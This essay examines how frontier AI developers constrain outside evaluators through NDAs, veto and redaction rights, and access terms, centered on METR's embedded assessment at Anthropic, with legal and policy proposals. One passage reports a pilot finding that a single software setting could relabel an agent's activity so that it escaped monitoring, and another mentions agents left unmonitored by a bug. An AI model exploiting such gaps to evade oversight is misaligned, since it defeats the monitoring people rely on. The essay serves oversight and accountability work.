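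The effect of the second measure depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organizations. Keeping one person from moving between two rivals' offices in the same month is a fairly ordinary precaution, and METR already separates its projects internally. A ban on whole organizations would be much more damaging. METR staff started an assessment inside Anthropic on August 12, 2026, and METR published an investigation of an OpenAI security incident on August 26. Under a strict version of the ban, METR might have had to choose between the two. Few evaluators have METR's experience, and under such a ban they could make fewer comparisons between companies.

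### How the companies replied

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work.

This reply makes the anonymous account easier to believe. A right to sign off on a report is an approval right, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Anthropic's reason for it is also weak. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct the mistake by commenting on a draft, as companies did in METR's pilot earlier that year. If the evaluator still disagreed, Anthropic could publish a response.

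The reply also described Anthropic's terms for established partners a little too favorably. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports for a year, yet Anthropic still held a veto over the review that METR published on October 20, a week after the Reuters story. METR had begun that review under older terms, so Anthropic may have been describing the terms it was moving to.

OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Stan wrote that the company usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. This is a clear retreat from the publication clause that OpenAI released in 2025, which required its written approval for any publication. But evaluators would want to know who decides whether a cut is large, because removing a single number, such as the failure rate, can matter more than removing five pages.

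Reuters also saw a contract with a statement that developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that's true, at least some developers have accepted far looser terms than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking. But the statement describes other developers' practice and could be partly meant to persuade the next company to sign. It's weaker evidence than a signed clause binding a named developer.

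Another person, who knew of past dealings with the developers, told Reuters that the arguments keep recurring because the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk is sometimes information the developer considers crucial intellectual property. A contract can't remove that overlap and can only determine who decides how to handle it.

### METR's principles and Anthropic's terms

METR published its approach to risk assessment on October 14. When a company can redact a report, the transparency rules in that approach allow METR to disclose whether the company removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material.

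These rights improve on the pilot, in which METR left many redactions unmarked, but they don't limit how much a company may remove. An evaluator could follow the rules and still publish little more than a conclusion and a list of missing evidence.

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

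METR spelled out the redaction terms when it published its first results in November:

| Anthropic may | METR may |
|---|---|
| Redact any non-public information in METR's posts | Disclose that Anthropic has redacted something |
| Do so without METR's agreement | Disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information |

METR's summary of these terms does not include a veto. Anthropic also could not use its redaction right to remove public facts or METR's reasoning about them.

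The status of a conclusion based on secret data is less certain. If METR works out from confidential figures that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, a lawyer could call that conclusion non-public information, because the public did not know it. METR wrote that it was able to "freely share" its highest-level conclusions about risk. An evaluator negotiating a similar contract should ask for an explicit right to share such conclusions, because the phrase "any non-public information" could otherwise cover them.

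### Accenture and the question of pay

Anthropic had an embedded evaluator before METR. In September, it gave that role to Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and acknowledged in its announcement that such arrangements should not be funded this way. It is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and has had early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

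In its October statement, Anthropic said it wants evaluators with expertise in how evaluations go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture can take Anthropic's money without depending on the company, but the team that does the work and the executive who sold it may care a great deal about whether Anthropic renews the contract.

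Faculty may also be one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic reviews and approves. If so, Anthropic both pays Faculty and approves its report, the combination most likely to make readers doubt a favorable finding. METR had better terms on both points. As usual, it took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

### The first result

METR published two documents about Anthropic on November 5. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This speedup matters for safety because models could advance faster than anyone can test them.

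According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR started before Amodei made his September promise, so the publication terms were probably still changing while it collected evidence.

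METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can check part of this. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

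Embedded access gave the public some data that would otherwise have stayed private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding scores from internal models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

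But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to keep back secrets that might help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without giving away the secret. Combined with the rest of the assessment, the gaps look like this:

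| Subject | What readers learned | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | About twice the earlier rate, with a wide margin of error | Key intermediate measures that informed this judgment |
| Algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computing power | METR had seen estimates of it | The estimates |
| Bottlenecks that might slow research down | METR observed none that would prevent further acceleration | The detailed analysis |
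| Future models | METR had seen forecasts for one | The forecasts |

The bottlenecks illustrate the problem. They largely determine what the headline figure means for the future. If Anthropic will soon run short of computing power or good experiments to run, speed may not increase beyond a doubling. Without bottlenecks, next year's figure could be much higher. METR's conclusion points to this second, more alarming possibility, but readers can't check it.

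They had more reason to worry because the missing evidence was not clear-cut. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

In March, METR (2026) judged that publishing the five passages redacted from Anthropic's sabotage report would have had some downside for the company without much improving public understanding of the risk. In November, by contrast, the redacted material was central to the question METR had come to answer.

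### The difference between 1.97 and 2

The second document was METR's review of the automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report. The number involved was smaller but had larger consequences for the company.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

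The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

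A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, which is a meaningless difference when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Yet a reader of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

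This is the best evidence so far that the new terms work. METR used a private document to show that a public statement was less informative than it looked, and Anthropic allowed the number to be published. But METR had also criticized Anthropic while the company held a veto, so the episode doesn't prove that removing the veto mattered. Anthropic also had little to gain by then from hiding the figure, because it had already told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

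The headline finding is a weaker test because a company about to sell shares might welcome an independent evaluator's announcement that its products are improving twice as fast as before. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat a finding that was bad for both its reputation and its share price.

### The case for keeping the evidence secret

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is partly about safety. METR was investigating whether AI research is speeding up dangerously. Publishing a detailed account of how Anthropic achieved its speed, including which methods worked and where the bottlenecks were, could help other developers speed up too, which might worsen the problem METR was investigating.

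Allowing redactions may also give evaluators access to more information. Anthropic showed METR data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. It is unlikely to have done so if METR could publish whatever it liked. A rule against all redactions could therefore leave evaluators with unredacted reports that cover much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but wrote that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it".

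Both arguments are reasonable, and the second is probably decisive while access is voluntary. The weakness of the first is that information that would speed up a rival's research is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so the company would want to hide it even if it had no concern for safety. Outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a borderline case. The information in the redacted categories also doesn't all seem equally dangerous. A competitor could use a training recipe directly but would learn much less from an estimate that algorithmic progress had sped up by, say, 60%, although the estimate might reveal that a particular line of research was worth pursuing.

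### Cotra's case for publishing it

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the November assessment, wrote her September essay in a personal capacity. The essay argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She concludes that it is premature for auditors to certify such claims and that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but in her view they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

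Cotra expects three benefits from what she calls "evidence transparency". Developers could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy and test them. She thinks this would happen mainly through publication, because sharing such details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast than employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. The public could also judge evaluators by their evidence and methods, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

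She accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, because companies need to protect their intellectual property and evaluators have limited time. METR's report on the OpenAI incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, she believed a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

The two sides' arguments apply mostly to different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cotra's argument is strongest for safety practices, such as how a company monitors its AI agents and how often the monitoring fails, because a rival that copied those practices would become safer. Anthropic's argument is strongest for methods that make models more capable. A study of research speed is almost entirely about such methods, which made it an especially hard first test for evidence transparency. The amount redacted in November is therefore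 not a good guide to what Anthropic would remove from a report on, for example, its monitoring system.

### A disagreement that outsiders cannot settle

Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Research requires both labor, from people or AI, and computing power on which to run experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power so that their extra ideas don't sit in a queue. Tadepalli used a model in which

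progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. If the company had left its compute unchanged, progress would have been 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. The extra labor alone therefore accounts for about 46% of the increase, and the rest depends on the additional compute. Tadepalli similarly put AI's share at less than half.

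METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But the compute used to train a finished model is different from the compute used for experiments, so METR could be right about the first and Tadepalli about the second. The answer affects whether Anthropic has met the second condition of its threshold. It also affects policy, since Tadepalli's estimate supports regulations that restrict research compute.

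Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could fairly attribute the result to AI. The rest is factual, and figures for Anthropic's research compute over the past two years would largely settle it, but Anthropic regards compute information as commercially sensitive. METR may have seen enough to know whether Tadepalli is right, but it may not be allowed to say so.

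### What ending a veto achieves

Without a veto, a company cannot keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public by blocking the whole report. This is a gain, particularly for warnings, which can be useful before anyone has proved them correct.

METR's right to disclose the redactions also led both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa to put them in their headlines. Anthropic may decide next time that some of the material is not worth more such coverage, though Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation.

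However, when the evidence is redacted, how persuasive a conclusion is depends on how much readers trust the evaluator. Suppose two readers both start with even odds that a company's research has sped up dramatically, and an evaluator announces that it has. The first reader thinks the evaluator would reach this conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, and so should now be about 82% confident. The second reader suspects that the evaluator is too close to the company, or that the data is too ambiguous, and puts the two figures at 70% and 50%. That reader should be only about 58% confident. If the evaluator could publish its evidence, the second reader could check the reasoning and might be persuaded.

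Ending the veto without limiting redaction therefore makes Gyges' complaints about METR's independence more important. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, and METR deserves credit for the disclosure. But a conflict of interest matters more when outsiders can't check the analysis, and here they couldn't see most of the best evidence. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it has a stake in how it describes what is missing.

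Anthropic could also control what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion that could be vetoed or redacted. The check was close to Amodei's September proposal that embedded evaluators verify that companies keep their safety commitments. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had canceled the check, which a strict NDA would not have allowed, but a right to publish is of little use to an evaluator without access to the data.

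An evaluator could protect itself against this by agreeing on a list of questions and publishing it before starting work, but it still could not force the company to answer them. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should want to see the full report, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence, and if they kept it confidential, Anthropic would not have to reveal it to competitors.

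## Legal limits, academic studies and proposals for standard terms

Some limits on secrecy apply regardless of a tester's bargaining power. American law protects certain reports and reviews even if an NDA forbids them, and a voluntary European code calls for developers to give evaluators access. Researchers have proposed standard terms that would go much further.

### What an NDA cannot forbid

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives testers immunity for disclosing a developer's trade secrets in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official, as long as they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal.

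The immunity covers contractors because it protects any "individual" from liability under federal or state trade-secret law. Employers must give notice of the immunity in contracts that govern an employee's use of confidential information, and the statute counts individual contractors and consultants as employees. If a developer leaves this notice out of a red-teamer's NDA and later sues her under the Act, the developer cannot recover attorney fees or punitive damages.

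The immunity does not expressly extend to contract law. National Law Review's *NDA Alert* notes that claims such as breach of fiduciary duty apparently fall outside the immunity, and a claim for breach of the NDA might too. A judge could well refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but the statute doesn't guarantee that.

The immunity also applies only if the tester suspects a violation of law, and releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. It would probably not have helped Nathan Labenz, who raised safety concerns about GPT-4 rather than allegations of lawbreaking.

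People who test a product as consumers have some protection for their opinions. The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voids any term in a form contract that forbids individuals to review or assess a company's products or penalizes them for doing so. A form contract has standard terms that a business uses when selling or leasing goods or services, and that the individual has no real chance to negotiate.

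The exceptions remove much of this protection before launch. A developer may still forbid disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which probably include most of what a tester learns about an unannounced model. Contracts with independent contractors are exempt, so the law doesn't protect paid red-teamers. A developer that gives testers free access could also argue that it isn't selling anything. The law should be more useful after launch, if an NDA still forbids customers from criticizing a product that anyone can buy.

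The same law voids terms that make individuals transfer the rights in their reviews or feedback, although it allows a non-exclusive license. Its exception for confidential information applies to bans on disclosure, not to transfers of rights. Meta's terms for its AI glasses, which assign participants' feedback to Meta, could therefore be partly void if a court decided that Meta used them in the course of selling the glasses. Neither federal statute mentions pre-release testing, so such predictions are uncertain.

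### State laws on whistleblowers

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees but not outside testers. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

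An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors. Legislators removed that protection in a set of changes meant to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation even if they take part in a government investigation. It suggests that someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

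This omission is serious because developers often hire outsiders for the work most likely to reveal a danger, and can retaliate by not inviting them back.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader, according to the Institute for Law and AI. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Significant harm to one person can be enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is less clear whether New York's law would help an evaluator's employee, who doesn't work for the developer.

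SB 53 helps outside testers indirectly, because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a contractor got a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent and the developer then announced that no tester had managed this, she could report the announcement to the attorney general as a suspected violation. The federal immunity should protect her from a trade-secret suit, but SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending her contract.

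SB 53 also makes it harder to hide outside testing, because large developers must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that redacts documents it must publish under the law has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. These rules apply to the developer's own documents, not to an evaluator's report.

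### What the EU's code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

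Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code requires "appropriate" access but does not define it precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training data, and past test results. But the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less than two weeks after receiving the final snapshot.

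The code's main rules on publication concern monitoring after launch. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on these evaluators' prompts or the resulting outputs without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A signatory may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

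Samwald and colleagues settled how long a developer may delay a report and whether it may train on the tests, which OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts left open. However, the code does not clearly extend these protections to evaluators who test a model before its release, when a delay of 30 business days could make a warning useless.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" access more concrete. They surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on openly available models, and consulted experts. They divided access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. They also defined three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level below.

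| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, and versions without safeguards | The system prompt, the model's tools, risky topics in the training data, and how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's data) and the probabilities of possible outputs | Detailed evaluation methods and non-public tool settings | At least 20 business days |
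| AL3 | The model's internal calculations and more flexible fine-tuning | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal evaluation reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 200 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.999^200). With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator may be able to estimate the rate directly, at least for short answers.

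The authors think AL2 is "clearly within reach". Developers have let outsiders fine-tune models, change how a model selects its outputs, and see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. These precedents are good evidence that each kind of access is feasible, but weaker evidence that a developer would offer all of them at once, because they come from different companies and tests.

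AL3 is more speculative. At the time, the authors knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to a closed model's internals. They also found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Even AL1 would give many evaluators more time than they get now. The authors acknowledge that they had to rely on public information and may have misjudged what companies provide in private.

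Standard levels would make contracts easier to negotiate and compare. An evaluator could ask for AL2 access to the model and AL1 information instead of negotiating each item separately. But the levels do not cover publication, so a contract could grant extensive access and still bar the evaluator from disclosing its findings.

### Terms for evaluators inside a company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, covers more of the contract. It draws on earlier AI evaluations and on inspections in industries such as banking and nuclear power to identify seven questions that developers and embedded evaluators need to settle.

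*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the developer and evaluators agree on access rights before work begins. Evaluators would get the same access as employees doing similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. They could request more access when they found something unexpected. The developer would grant such requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluator.

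The proposed terms would have entitled METR to a reason when Anthropic dropped the planned check on its use of computing power, but would not have guaranteed METR the data.

The contract would also set rules for evaluators' notes. It could forbid copies outside the office, set dates for deletion, or have a third party hold them in escrow. Courts use similar precautions in patent cases, where experts inspect source code on secured computers and may not take copies away. The authors warn, however, that a developer with too much control over notes could undermine the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who had to leave every note behind would struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputed.

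Under the proposal, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable. Anthropic had a much broader right in METR's November assessment, where it could redact any non-public information.

The main evidence that such assessments are workable comes from two short pilots. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it escaped monitoring. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

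That summer, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its security incident. OpenAI agreed to further visits when they needed more information, and they spent six days there in total, but they still could not query the model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. This exception is small but valuable because the confidentiality clause OpenAI released in 2025 kept even a contract's terms secret.

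The pilots are good evidence that companies can host evaluators and benefit from their findings. But neither pilot is known to have included the narrow redaction right the authors want, so they are poor evidence that companies will accept it. Inspections in other industries don't show whether companies will accept it either, since the inspectors usually have legal powers.

### Independence and minimum standards

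*Frontier AI Auditing* examines how outsiders could check the safety and security of a whole company, not just its individual models. The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organization that promotes such audits. He and his co-authors studied existing AI assessments and compared them with audits and inspections in older industries.

*Frontier AI Auditing* bases how much access auditors get on how much confidence the public needs in the result. It defines four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

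They propose sharing the most sensitive material with only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive NDA. Another option is to have an AI system summarize information that no auditor may see directly, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would also stop companies from shopping for the most compliant auditor. Today a developer can reject METR's terms and hire someone else, but if every auditor required the right to publish, switching auditors would not avoid that requirement.

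To show that this is practical, the authors point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. These examples support their claim that outsiders can examine a company closely and still keep its secrets, but a company usually shares them with a buyer because it wants a sale, or with an auditor because the law requires it. Several authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they understand the problems well but may benefit if audits become compulsory.

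Some protections might not need a contract. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure evaluator access in which, according to Google DeepMind's staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An evaluator with secret questions should prefer this to a promise not to train on them, because it would not have to check whether the developer had kept the promise.

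The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to test the characteristics in question. It also recommends giving them the system prompt, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant.

The forum has since set out conditions for embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites them and recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the results. OpenAI's stated payment policy meets the condition on payments. Anthropic's paid arrangement with Faculty might not meet the condition on commercial ties.

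*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government proposal from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, would make openness the default. It recommends publishing enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. METR's November report on Anthropic fell well short of that, with most of its best evidence redacted.

### The safe harbor for good-faith testing

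In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing AI models in good faith. The proposal was mainly meant to help people testing public models, who could lose their accounts for doing what developers pay red-teamers to do. Such promises are already common in cybersecurity. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organizations treat good-faith research as authorized if it follows their published rules.

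Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against evaluators, which gives evaluators a partial safe harbor. But safe harbors had not become standard practice by 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still recommended them. OpenAI's general business agreement still bans bypassing its safeguards and states no exception for researchers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limiting safe harbor protection to auditors who follow established good practice, so that people harmed by careless testing can still seek compensation. An early-access contract would also need to protect publication, because a promise not to sue over testing is of limited use to an evaluator whom the developer can still sue for describing the results.

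### Would a right to publish reduce access?

Developers can refuse most outside evaluations, so stronger rights for evaluators could lead developers to grant less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* repeatedly acknowledges this risk. By refusing, developers avoid the bad publicity an evaluation may bring and the possibility of having to hand over documents about it in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). That wording leaves the decision largely with the developer.

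One compromise is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but requires disclosure of the assessment's existence, purpose and dates. This is better for the public than the silent exits METR allowed in its four-company pilot. A developer might still prefer it to a guaranteed right to publish, because readers would learn that it had blocked findings but not what they were. The paper discusses exit clauses but leaves them out of its main recommendations, and it calls for guarantees that developers cannot block findings.

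The size of the trade-off depends on how often developers would refuse access without a veto over publication. Suppose that with a veto, developers would allow 10 evaluations a year and block 2 of the reports, so 8 would be published. If evaluators had a fixed right to publish, more than 8 would be published as long as developers refused fewer than 2 of those evaluations. More generally, if developers would block a share *b* of reports with a veto and refuse a share *d* of evaluations without one, a fixed right produces more published reports when *d* < *b*.

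Counting reports leaves out important effects on both sides. The developers most likely to refuse terms without a veto may be the ones that would have used it, in which case the public loses few reports. Even then, an unpublished evaluation can make a model safer, as when Anthropic quickly fixed the bug METR had found. However, a veto can lead evaluators to soften reports that the developer then approves, and blocked reports are probably more alarming than average.

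The available evidence suggests that developers will accept a right to publish conclusions, at least for METR. The four companies in its pilot took part even though they had no right to approve the public report, and Anthropic apparently gave up its veto while granting METR much deeper access. These cases are evidence that a right to publish does not always reduce access.

A right to publish the underlying evidence would probably be harder to obtain. In both cases the companies kept control of their non-public facts, and Anthropic used that control extensively. Both cases involved an established evaluator and came at a time when the companies had reasons to appear open. A new evaluator that demanded the same rights might get no reply, and outsiders would never hear about it.

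Legal requirements could weaken developers' threat to refuse audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 now requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. A developer covered by the law cannot avoid audits altogether, but it can still look for an auditor that accepts weak publication rights unless regulators or auditors agree on minimum rights.
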